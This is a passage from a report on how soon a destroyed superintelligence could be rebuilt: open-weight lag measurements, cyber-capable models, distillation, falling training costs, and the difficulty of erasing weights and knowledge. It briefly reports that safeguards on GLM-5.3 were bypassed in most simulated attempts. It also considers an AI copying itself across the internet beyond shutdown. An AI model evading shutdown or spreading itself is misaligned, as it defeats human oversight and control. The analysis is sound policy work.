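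By this method the lag averaged four months between January and late May 2026. The test for "not significantly better" is lenient. Because the index is uncertain, Epoch recalculates the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counts the open-weight model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of them. If catching up instead requires a higher score on the index itself, the average lag is six months.

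The choice of test affects the measured lag for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026. It scored 151.6, compared with 150.0 for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, and 153.5 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025. On the strict test, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind because it scored below Gemini 3 Pro. But the two models' uncertainty ranges overlap, so on the lenient test Kimi K2.6 might count as having caught up with Gemini 3 Pro, which would make the lag shorter.

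The average difference in score was 8 points. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. The same data can therefore support a lag of four, six or seven months.

Other groups have got similar results with other tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a different index, on which GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched an OpenAI model released 3.4 months earlier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found GLM-5.2 similar overall to a model from six months earlier.

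In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the lag between open-weight models and the leading models at 4 to 7 months for cyberattacks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. The 7-month figure comes from simulated networks in which the model has to carry out a long attack by itself. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI has fewer networks than short tasks and treats the network comparison as weaker evidence, but a long attack is closer to what a real attacker would do.

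| Source | Ability tested | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | General | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyberattacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyberattacks | 6 to 7 months |

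These figures probably understate the real gap. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively for the public tests. The leading companies also don't always release their best models. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, a rival that appears five months behind is really eight. This would matter a great deal with a superintelligence, whose developer might never release it. AISI points out a smaller error in the other direction. Its testers made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models.

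The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. The best ECI score rose from 159 in late April 2026 to 174 on 9 November, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. That pace is almost twice the earlier rate of 14 points a year. At the new rate, a model four months behind the frontier is about 9 points below it, up from 5 at the old rate. Bogaart and colleagues warn that Fable's score is just one data point.

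The leading American companies are much closer to each other. Between 5 and 19 February 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each released a model, and Epoch AI scored all three between 155.3 and 156.6. At the rate of progress then, scores rose by that much in about five weeks. This fits Amodei's statement that the top companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The gap between these companies is more relevant to rebuilding than the lag of open-weight models, since the next company to build a superintelligence would probably be another leader.

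Open-weight models matter more for how soon an individual could have the same capability. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single gaming chip costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. Small models are more likely to be tuned for particular benchmarks, so the practical lag may be somewhat longer. This lag is also only the time until a person can run such a model at home, after a company with far more chips has trained it.

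### Matching Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind Project Glasswing, on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general release. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. AISI counts the two models among the largest jumps in cyber ability it has seen, and O'Reilly (2026) quotes a description of GPT-5.5 as "Mythos-like hacking, open to all". By late June, OpenAI's specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber was beating Anthropic's newer Claude Mythos 5 on important benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). A leading model takes longer than 16 days to develop, so OpenAI must have been almost finished when Anthropic made its announcement, which means the two companies made the same unusually large advance in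 parallel.

The first open-weight model to come close was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai announced the model on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. If GLM-5.3's August weights count as a match, the lag was less than five months.

It is debatable whether rivals have matched Mythos Preview. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, wrote for Anthropic that models with similar capabilities "have now arrived". They also used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in calling its release dangerous, but there is also outside evidence of the model's abilities. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym,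 a test of finding known flaws, and beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Epoch AI's researchers had it build working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that the developers had published but not yet delivered to users. They could not do the same with Chrome.

Other tests put GLM-5.3 further back. It completed three of 13 multi-stage simulated attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but behind the leaders, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 where the best closed models stood on Epoch AI's cyber index six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August, that is January or February, before Mythos Preview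 became public.

There is less doubt about Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that it did about as well as Mythos 5, released in June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach that level. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network, and Mythos 5 is no longer Anthropic's best model.

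| Model | Date | Time since Mythos Preview | Did it match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 23 April | 16 days | Roughly, yes |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | June | 2 months | No; similar to Anthropic models from November and February |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | August | 4 to 5 months | On some tests |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open-weight) | Weights in November | About 7 months | Yes, if Mythos 5 is at least as capable as Mythos Preview |

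In July AISI had warned that the lags it measured could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. Open-weight models did repeat it, after about the usual lag. So a developer whose model was well ahead of the trend did not have the capability to itself for long.

Z.ai also did it without training a new model from scratch. The company says *GLM-5.3* has the same pretrained base as GLM-5.2, and that every improvement came from further training in the two months between them. The model's cyber ability grew faster than the company expected, and its scores on tests of exploiting flaws more than doubled. If other dangerous capabilities also come mostly from the later stages of training, a country that watches only for very large pretraining runs could miss a rival catching up.

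### Two near-coincidences

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had "separately found weaknesses" in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Both had found them in the preceding months while testing unreleased models, and both had reported them to the US government. This looks like the kind of multiple discovery that Merton collected.

Outsiders can't tell whether the two companies found the same weaknesses. The companies have named no algorithm, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that they will not publish their methods. They are also withholding the exact dates of discovery, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), so outsiders can't calculate the lag between the discoveries.

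Within months of each other, two companies developed models that could find new flaws in important cryptography. If both models found the same flaws, that would be striking evidence that such discoveries are easy to repeat once models are good enough. If they found different ones, each company might have had its own discovery to itself for much longer. But the rebuilding argument is about who can build such a model, so it makes little difference which flaws they found.

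OpenAI also had a reason to look for weaknesses, because Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described in July how researchers using Mythos Preview found better attacks on two algorithms. The companies say the new weaknesses are unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattice cryptography, a family of methods designed to resist quantum computers. But anyone who read the July paper knew that this kind of search could succeed, much as governments knew after Hiroshima that an atomic bomb would work.

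The argument over the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, shows how hard it can be to establish that two results are independent. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September OpenAI published a proof that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. On 20 November the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge released a proof, made with extensive AI help, that blowup can happen with no outside force.

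Judging by the dates alone, one group followed another after ten weeks with a related but different result. Buckmaster says the influence ran the other way, and that OpenAI adopted the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster had also been using OpenAI's coding tool during the previous two months, but the company says his prompts could not have influenced its model.

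Only OpenAI's internal records could settle much of this, and even they might not settle all of it, because a rumour that a method looks promising can save a group months of trying others without leaving any trace in a training log. Influence between AI companies is generally hard to trace, because their researchers change employers, meet at conferences and use each other's products. When two companies reach the same capability within weeks of each other, the timing doesn't show that either could have done it alone.

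### How much distillation explains

On the day OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

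Accounts differ on how much of China's AI progress comes from using US models to train Chinese ones. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters quotes an unnamed US official who says Washington considers this the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended the practice in July as a standard technique.

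The difference in chips makes the American view plausible. Bogaart and colleagues report that the United States has received 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022, and China about 10%. With about a seventh as much compute, Chinese companies must be getting help from somewhere or using their chips much more efficiently. Researchers at the security company Graphistry also suggested that Z.ai had distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to Axios.

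But the White House said in an April memorandum that distilled models don't match the full performance of the originals and only appear comparable on some benchmarks. If so, distillation can't explain how a follower has really caught up. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, thinks the memorandum was already out of date, citing the cyber ability of GLM-5.1, an earlier Z.ai model. A company can distil a stronger model to get a good starting point, then improve the result with its own reinforcement learning. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 partly by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, which would not require anyone else's answers.

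Anthropic let so few organisations use Mythos Preview that Z.ai and Moonshot would have found it hard to collect many of its answers. Open-weight models still reached a similar level within months. But GPT-5.5 was on sale for most of that time, so this shows only that withholding one model does not prevent distillation when another company sells one just as good.

The dispute matters for rebuilding because distillation requires answers from a stronger model. Suppose a Chinese company can match an American leader in 6 months with distillation but would need 18 months without it. If someone destroyed the leading system before anyone had collected its answers, the company would need the full 18 months, and the lags measured in 2026 would greatly understate the delay. If distillation saves only a month or two, destroying the system would slow the company very little.

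The dispute over distillation matters much less for the leading American companies. In February 2026, three of them were within about five weeks of each other, and no model was far enough ahead for the others to gain much by distilling it. Even if every Chinese company depended entirely on distillation, destroying one American company's system would leave at least two other American companies with most of what they needed to build another.

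### Rivals who were already working on it

In the simple model of the wait, an average of five months corresponds to a combined rate of 2.4 per year, nearly five times the rate in the original example. The chance of a second system within a year would be 91%. This is a reasonable first guess if the destroyed superintelligence came from a leading company using much the same methods as its rivals. It assumes that governments do not interfere and that superintelligence is no harder to match than the systems of 2026.

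The guess fails for a company that has not already started. OpenAI did not build GPT-5.5 in the 16 days after it heard about Mythos Preview, and DeepSeek had been training language models for more than a year before o1 appeared. In these cases, the lag behind the leader is much shorter than the time the work took, because it leaves out years of preparation. For France's atomic bomb, the lag was longer than the time the work took. A new group would have to hire experts, obtain chips and learn skills that the leaders already have.

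These lags are even less informative about the lone researcher in the thought experiment. All the companies in this section had large budgets or a published method, and they were pursuing the same few kinds of improvement. When DeepSeek set out to match o1, it knew that OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, could send the model questions, and had o1's published scores to aim for. A researcher who worked in secret and lost everything would leave others none of that help.

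## Whether falling costs would let one researcher build it

The number of people who could repeat a lone researcher's work depends on what the researcher needed. If public ideas and an ordinary computer were enough, thousands of people could repeat it. If the work took a vast data centre, only large companies and states could, and if it took a very rare insight, perhaps nobody could for decades.

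Even tiny individual chances add up when enough people have the means. Suppose 20,000 people do, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding in any year. In the simple model of the wait, their combined rate is 2 per year and the average wait is six months, compared with two years for the five groups in the original example. A barrier would have to cut each person's yearly chance to about one in six million to give a 90% chance of 30 years without a second system.

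### The case for a lone builder

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that a small group could build a superintelligence with very little equipment. He doesn't think large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, will ever become superintelligent, but he expects someone to discover a different kind of AI that learns much more efficiently. He guesses that one gaming chip would be enough to train such a system from scratch to human level, with a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language models in 2022. If he is right, tens of thousands of people and groups could then train a superintelligence.

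Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. The genome is small, so the brain's design must be fairly simple, and evolution changed it little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people used that one design to invent farming, computers and rockets. He thinks most of this ability comes from the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he regards as more or less a single learning algorithm spread over about 100 million similar units. Nobody knows how the algorithm works, but he takes its existence as proof that there is a much better method to find.

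Finding it could take a while, and Byrnes guesses that superintelligence is 5 to 25 years away. But he thinks that once a system of the new kind does anything impressive, perhaps 30 person-years of work or less, over two years at most, would make it superintelligent. By his account, *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario from the group behind Plan A, puts the equivalent figure in the millions of person-years.

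Byrnes expects such a sudden jump because the new kind of AI would not learn by imitation. Language models copy human writing, which makes them useful long before they can go beyond it. He compares the new kind to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. AlphaZero started from nothing, but it needed little extra work to get from the level of a skilled human to far above it.

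If Byrnes is right, destroying the first superintelligence after the idea behind it became public would barely delay the next. Monitoring large data centres would hardly help, and he thinks governments have almost no chance of stopping researchers from experimenting with small models and publishing the results.

One objection is that somebody would already have found such a powerful method if it existed. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare where there are large profits to make, but he gives a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also cites the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that nobody had proved despite a $1 million prize. A proof made with AI arrived in November 2026, so the example now also suggests that AI systems might find Byrnes's new method before any lone researcher does. The companies with the most AI systems would then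 probably be the first to build a superintelligent AI with it. Byrnes expected language models to remain research aids, much like search engines, but that looks doubtful now that AI systems do much of the work of building their successors.

Commenters under *Foom & Doom 1* raised other doubts. One pointed out that several alternatives to the Transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all language models, perform about as well as it does. This could mean that they share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. Someone replied that the bottleneck might be the general approach they share, which Byrnes expects to change.

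Another commenter saw no compelling reason to expect a new approach within five or ten years if language models stall, since neuroscientists have long studied the brain without finding its algorithm. The best reply was that falling costs could let many more people afford experiments using as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime, which is very roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. That much computation cost about $200,000 when the commenter wrote, and the price should fall to around $30,000 in five years. Even so, the commenter thought these reasons alone justified no more than about a 25% chance of such a system within ten years.

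A training run of that size would need approval under the MIRI agreement, but anyone could finish it in about seven months on the 16 H100 chips that the agreement lets people keep without monitoring. So the agreement might fail even if Byrnes's estimate of a single gaming chip is far too low.

The brain is good evidence that far more efficient learning is possible, but much weaker evidence that anyone will soon work out how to do it, or that the resulting system would be cheap to train on chips people can buy.

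### What a leading model takes today

Training a leading model with known methods is far beyond one person's means. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the final training run of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, took 30.84 million hours on H100 chips, or about 3,500 years on a single chip. At $3 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $93 million. DeepSeek-V3 took 2.79 million hours on somewhat weaker chips, which would cost about $8 million at the same price. Neither cost includes salaries, data or failed experiments.

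According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. Two years of that growth would raise the cost of a run from the Llama run's level to more than $1 billion, even with cheaper chips.

A person trying to match the best models of the day therefore falls further behind every year. But a superintelligence that somebody has already built is what Toner calls a fixed capability, which gets cheaper over time. Part of the saving comes from better chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that the amount of computation a dollar buys increases about 1.3-fold a year, though better methods have saved much more than chips have.

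### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Estimates of the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability range from 3× to 60×, as Barnett notes, partly because researchers measure the fall differently.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the lowest figure, about 3× a year. It draws on more than 200 results from two standard tests of predicting text, and finds that the compute needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

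Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability by combining 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F and the quality of its methods b:

C = k ln F + b

Comparing models that Meta had trained at several sizes with the same methods gave an average k of 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The result depends heavily on k. Meta's LLaMA 2 models alone give 4× a year, but its LLaMA 3.1 models give 20×, because a smaller k means that more of the improvement is attributed to better methods.

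The 60× figure comes from Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of many capability levels, Scher found the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached that level with less compute than any before them, and fitted a line to the fall in compute needed. The estimated rates of decline had a weighted average of 60× a year and a median of 16×.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute | Uncertainty |
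|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 3× | About 1.5× to 64× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Scher, median across levels | 16× | |
| Scher, weighted average | 60× | |
| Scher's expectation for the following year | 20× | 2× to 200× |

A LessWrong commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objects that a few wasteful models drive Scher's results. Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 apparently relied on a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so others could easily match them with less. This makes Scher's measure a poor guide to how quickly the best methods improve, but it may be the better measure for rebuilding, because a company's first superintelligence could well be wasteful too. If a lone researcher had trained the first one on a small budget, others would have much less waste to remove.

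Anson Ho (2026), who led the first two studies, reviews the evidence in *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess is 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. He uses two models to show how badly a small sample can mislead. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute, which as a yearly trend would be 5¹², or more than 200 million times. Ho also accepts the criticism that his 2024 study wrongly assumed every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time. Correcting this could lower the estimate a great deal. On the other hand, none of the studies fully captures improvements in the later stages of training.

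Ho thinks much of what people call algorithmic progress is really better data, including data that other AI models produce. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of the abilities of a larger model, BERT, for 3% of BERT's compute, but someone had to train BERT first. If no superintelligence or saved outputs were left to distil, the cost of rebuilding might fall more slowly than these estimates suggest.

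### The price of GPT-2

The cost of matching one model, OpenAI's GPT-2, provides a more concrete series. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has repeatedly tried to do it for less money. The programmer Simon Willison's *nanochat* describes the October 2025 version, and Willison (2026) quotes the figures for 2019 and January 2026. The July 2024 figure is from Best of AI's *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (2024).

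| Date | Chips and time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 (OpenAI's original) | 32 Google TPU v3 chips for 7 days | About $43,000 |
| July 2024 | 8 H100s for 24 hours | $672 |
| October 2025 | 8 H100s for 12 hours | About $290 |
| January 2026 | 8 H100s for 3 hours | $73 |

The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5× a year. It fell a little over 2× a year until July 2024 and about 4× a year after that. Part of the recent acceleration may simply reflect how much effort Karpathy and others put into it. The comparison is also rough, because the 2024 version was tested less thoroughly.

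In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, Karpathy attributes the fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 to better hardware, software, algorithms and data. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests a possible breakdown: 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from making the program run faster on particular chips, and 8× from better data. Multiplied together, the factors other than hardware give 100×, or 1.9× a year, which is well below the lowest of the main estimates.

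Byrnes argues that some of these savings can't continue indefinitely. For example, a programmer can stop a chip from sitting idle, but can't use more than 100% of it. He thinks that core learning algorithms, apart from the Transformer, have improved less than tenfold since 2018. He notes that he has no experience training language models, and his breakdown is a guess. GPT-2 is also tiny by current standards, so the series could miss improvements that work only in larger models.

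### From $1 billion to $100,000

Suppose the first system costs C to train. Better methods divide the cost by a each year, and cheaper chips divide it by h, so after T years it is C / (a × h)^T. The time until a rebuild fits a budget of B is therefore

T = ln(C / B) / ln(a × h).

The table uses a first cost of $1 billion and h = 1.35, slightly above the measured trend in price-performance. A small company might be able to afford $10 million, and some individuals can afford $100,000.

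| Yearly algorithmic gain, a | Years until it costs $10 million | Years until it costs $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (progress stops) | 15 | 31 |
| 1.9 (as for GPT-2) | 4.9 | 9.8 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| 60 | 1.0 | 2.1 |

These inputs are illustrative, since nobody knows what a first superintelligence would cost. If it cost $10 billion, a person with $100,000 would have to wait another 1.6 years at a = 3, or almost eight more years if algorithmic progress had stopped. The formula covers only the final training run. A builder would also have to pay for experiments and know the best methods, many of which companies keep secret.

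If governments do nothing, it probably doesn't matter much whether an individual could afford a rebuild in two years or seven, because a rival company would already have built one. The timing matters more if governments stop the companies. If only chips got cheaper, an individual could afford a rebuild in 31 years, so a barrier that has to last 30 years could just barely hold. If algorithms also improved by just 10% a year, the 31 years would shrink to 23.

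### Whether progress would continue under a ban

Methods might not keep improving at the same pace if governments banned large training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without some of the main innovations of recent years. Most of these innovations each saved less than half the compute, and all of them together reduced it by less than a factor of ten.

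The big exception was the switch from the LSTM, an older type of neural network, to the Transformer. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 6× in a run of 10¹⁵ operations to 26× in one of 3 × 10¹⁶. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to much larger runs, then added the gain from developers' 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training data. Together, the two changes account for 88% of the gains the researchers could explain between 2017 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. So a few inventions that became more valuable as training runs grew could look like a steady flow of new ideas.

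If this is right, a lone researcher has benefited much less from algorithmic progress than a large company has. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the same work to compare the two. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency improved 21,400-fold (3.5× a year) for training runs that grew over time, but only 155-fold (1.9× a year) for a run that stayed at 10¹⁸ operations. At the slower rate, the formula gives a wait of about ten years for a $100,000 rebuild, up from about six. Almost all of the 155-fold gain came from the Transformer, so without another invention as good, progress at a fixed scale would be much slower.

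A limit on the size of training runs might therefore last longer than Scher and colleagues expected when they proposed one. Plan A, by contrast, tries to slow the discovery of new methods while training runs keep growing. This is harder because, as Forethought points out, larger runs make good methods more obvious. At today's scale, even a badly made Transformer might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, so researchers would almost certainly notice it.

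The evidence for this has large gaps. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ operations, but the conclusions extend to 10²³. The experiments also leave out the later stages of training and use published estimates of the effect of better data instead of testing it. Ho observes that models improved a great deal over the year before he wrote, although training compute grew little, and he thinks better data is the likelier explanation. DeepSeek-V3 needed only about an eleventh of the chip-hours of Llama 3.1 405B, but it may not be another counterexample, because according to Epoch AI the innovations that helped it most also work best at scale.

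A ban would probably also reduce spending on AI progress. Good data is expensive. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data and on simulated tasks for their models to practise on. Companies would have little reason to keep spending this money if they couldn't train or sell a better model.

Scher guessed informally that a ban would cut frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If methods then improved in proportion to the remaining effort, at 10% a gain of 10× a year would become 10^0.1, or 1.26×, and the wait until a rebuild cost $100,000 would rise from 3.5 years to 17. At 1%, the wait would be more than 28 years.

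The actual waits could be shorter than these. A government with a secret project would keep paying for research, and companies might sell chips they could no longer use, which would make computing cheaper for a while unless governments collected the chips first. But chip makers would have less money to develop better chips, which would lengthen the wait.

### If AI systems do the research

A fall in human research could matter much less if AI systems did the research instead. The MIRI agreement would let people keep using existing models, and developing better algorithms is largely the kind of intellectual work that AI could take over fairly early. Barnett warns that restrictions on human researchers would then be far less effective.

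In Karpathy's project, training a model that beat GPT-2 took about two hours by March 2026. After an AI agent looked for improvements, the time fell to 1.65 hours, according to Apidog's *Train your own ChatGPT*. The saving is useful, but the model is very small, so the result is weak evidence of how much AI could improve a large one.

Ho also describes a larger effect, in which AI systems that do research improve themselves. Researchers usually model this by assuming that doubling all the research ever done on AI multiplies efficiency by 2^r. If r is above 1, the improvement can get faster and faster without any more chips, and if r is below 1, it gradually fizzles out. Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Ho thinks one error makes them several times too low, because they assume algorithmic progress of 3× a year and he believes the rate is nearer 10×. But they also include gains that came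 from larger training runs rather than research, which makes them too high. Overall, he suspects that a shortage of compute would prevent runaway improvement.

He still gives about a 15% chance to an improvement as extreme as 100,000-fold in a year. At that rate, the cost of a $1 billion system would fall to $100,000 in less than ten months. AI researchers might also discover a method like the one Byrnes expects, which would need no large training run. Limiting training runs alone would not prevent either outcome, so governments would also have to restrict what people use existing models for.

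## What destroying a system or a programme achieves

How soon someone could rebuild a superintelligence depends partly on how much of the first one survived. A data centre is easy to wreck, but it is only one of the things they would need.

| What someone would have to remove | How they could do it | What could bring it back |
|---|---|---|
| The running system | Switch off or destroy its chips | Any copy of the weights |
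| Copies of the weights | Erase every disk that holds one | A single missed copy |
| The written method | Delete the code, data and notes | Backups, published papers or a new discovery |
| People's skill | Break up the team and train no successors | Practice on similar systems |
| The equipment | Confiscate or bomb the chips and the factories that make them | Money and several years |
| The knowledge that it worked | Keep the success secret from the start | Nothing needs to, because nobody can remove it once it is out |

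An air strike removes the running system and some of the equipment, and it may kill some of the people.

### Erasing every copy of the weights

The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, according to Barnett. They fit on a pocket-sized drive, and someone could send them out of the building over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours.

A leading model also exists in many copies from the start. Developers train it on many chips at once, which hold numerous copies of the weights, and they save checkpoints so that they can resume after a failure. An old checkpoint is nearly as useful as the finished model. If a training run takes 100 days and a checkpoint from day 90 survives, whoever has it can finish the model with ten more days of training.

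An honest developer might erase everything, but it would struggle to prove this to a rival. Barnett calls verifiable deletion "an unsolved problem". Tamper-proof logs of the training run would help, but they might miss weights extracted by measuring physical signals from the chips, such as their power use. The developer could extract weights this way more easily than any outsider, because it has the hardware. Inspectors who arrived after the training run also couldn't rule out an earlier theft. A cautious rival would therefore have to assume that a copy survived and keep watching the developer for years.

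A system that can act by itself might copy itself. Barnett cites a report by RAND, an American research organisation, that considers extreme responses to an AI spreading across the internet, including shutting down the internet and destroying electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses. Even these might fail, since some data centres are shielded against such pulses.

The lone researcher in the thought experiment is an easier case, because one person with one machine may have made only two or three copies, and a fire could destroy them all. But only the researcher would know whether there was another copy.

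### Whether people can forget how to build something

If every copy of the AI is gone, anyone who wants to build another needs to know how, and some of that knowledge may exist only in people's heads. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, challenge the common belief that nobody can uninvent the bomb. They distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, which they learn by practice and can't fully put into words. For example, most people who can ride a bicycle could not write instructions that would teach someone else to do it.

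If building nuclear weapons takes tacit knowledge, and the designers die without training successors, that knowledge is lost. A government that later wanted a bomb would still have the physics textbooks, but it would have to learn the craft again, which would be more like inventing the bomb than copying it.

MacKenzie and Spinardi give some of the evidence in a newspaper article about the same research, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* The physicist Eugene Wigner thought designing the bomb would be so easy that he advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos, but the laboratory needed several thousand staff. The Soviet Union and Britain both took longer to copy the first American bomb than the Americans had taken to build it. In the 1990s American designers had simulation programs of up to a million lines, but insisted that these did not replace human judgement. The United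 States then had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers, and the number was falling.

The slow copying is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war. MacKenzie and Spinardi also accept that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude bomb reasonably quickly. Lost skill would therefore delay a modern arsenal more than a first crude bomb. This makes the argument less reassuring when applied to AI, since a crude, inefficient superintelligence might be as dangerous as a well-designed one.

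Forgetting how to build nuclear weapons also takes deliberate effort. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, writes of "unmaking" the whole system that supports the weapons, including materials, skills, institutions and even what the weapons mean to people. A country that destroyed its warheads but kept its laboratories busy with similar work would lose much less of that knowledge.

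### Remaking Fogbank

The United States has partly forgotten how to make one component of its weapons. Fogbank is a classified material in the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. The government made Fogbank in the 1980s, stopped in the 1990s, and then dismantled the factory except for a small pilot plant.

In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, began planning to refurbish the W76 and needed more Fogbank. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the NNSA had kept few records of how Fogbank was made and that almost all the experts had retired or left. The NNSA considered a cheaper substitute that would be easier to make but dropped the idea, partly because it was confident it could make Fogbank again.

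The new factory opened about a year late. In March 2007 the agency discovered problems with the final batches, and a crash programme called "Code Blue" did not solve them in time. The first refurbished warhead was due in September 2007 and arrived a year later. The overrun came to $69 million: $22 million to fix the production problems, $23 million to develop a substitute after all, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant ready during the delay.

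In a reply reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency denied that it had ever lost the recipe, but said that the departure of experienced staff had made the work harder. By then it was making Fogbank that it considered at least as good as the original.

A Los Alamos article cited in NukeWatch's *Curating the Stockpile* explains how both accounts could be partly right. The trouble arose because the material needed an impurity that the old process had left in one of the ingredients and the modern process removed. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so even perfect records of what they believed they were doing would have omitted it.

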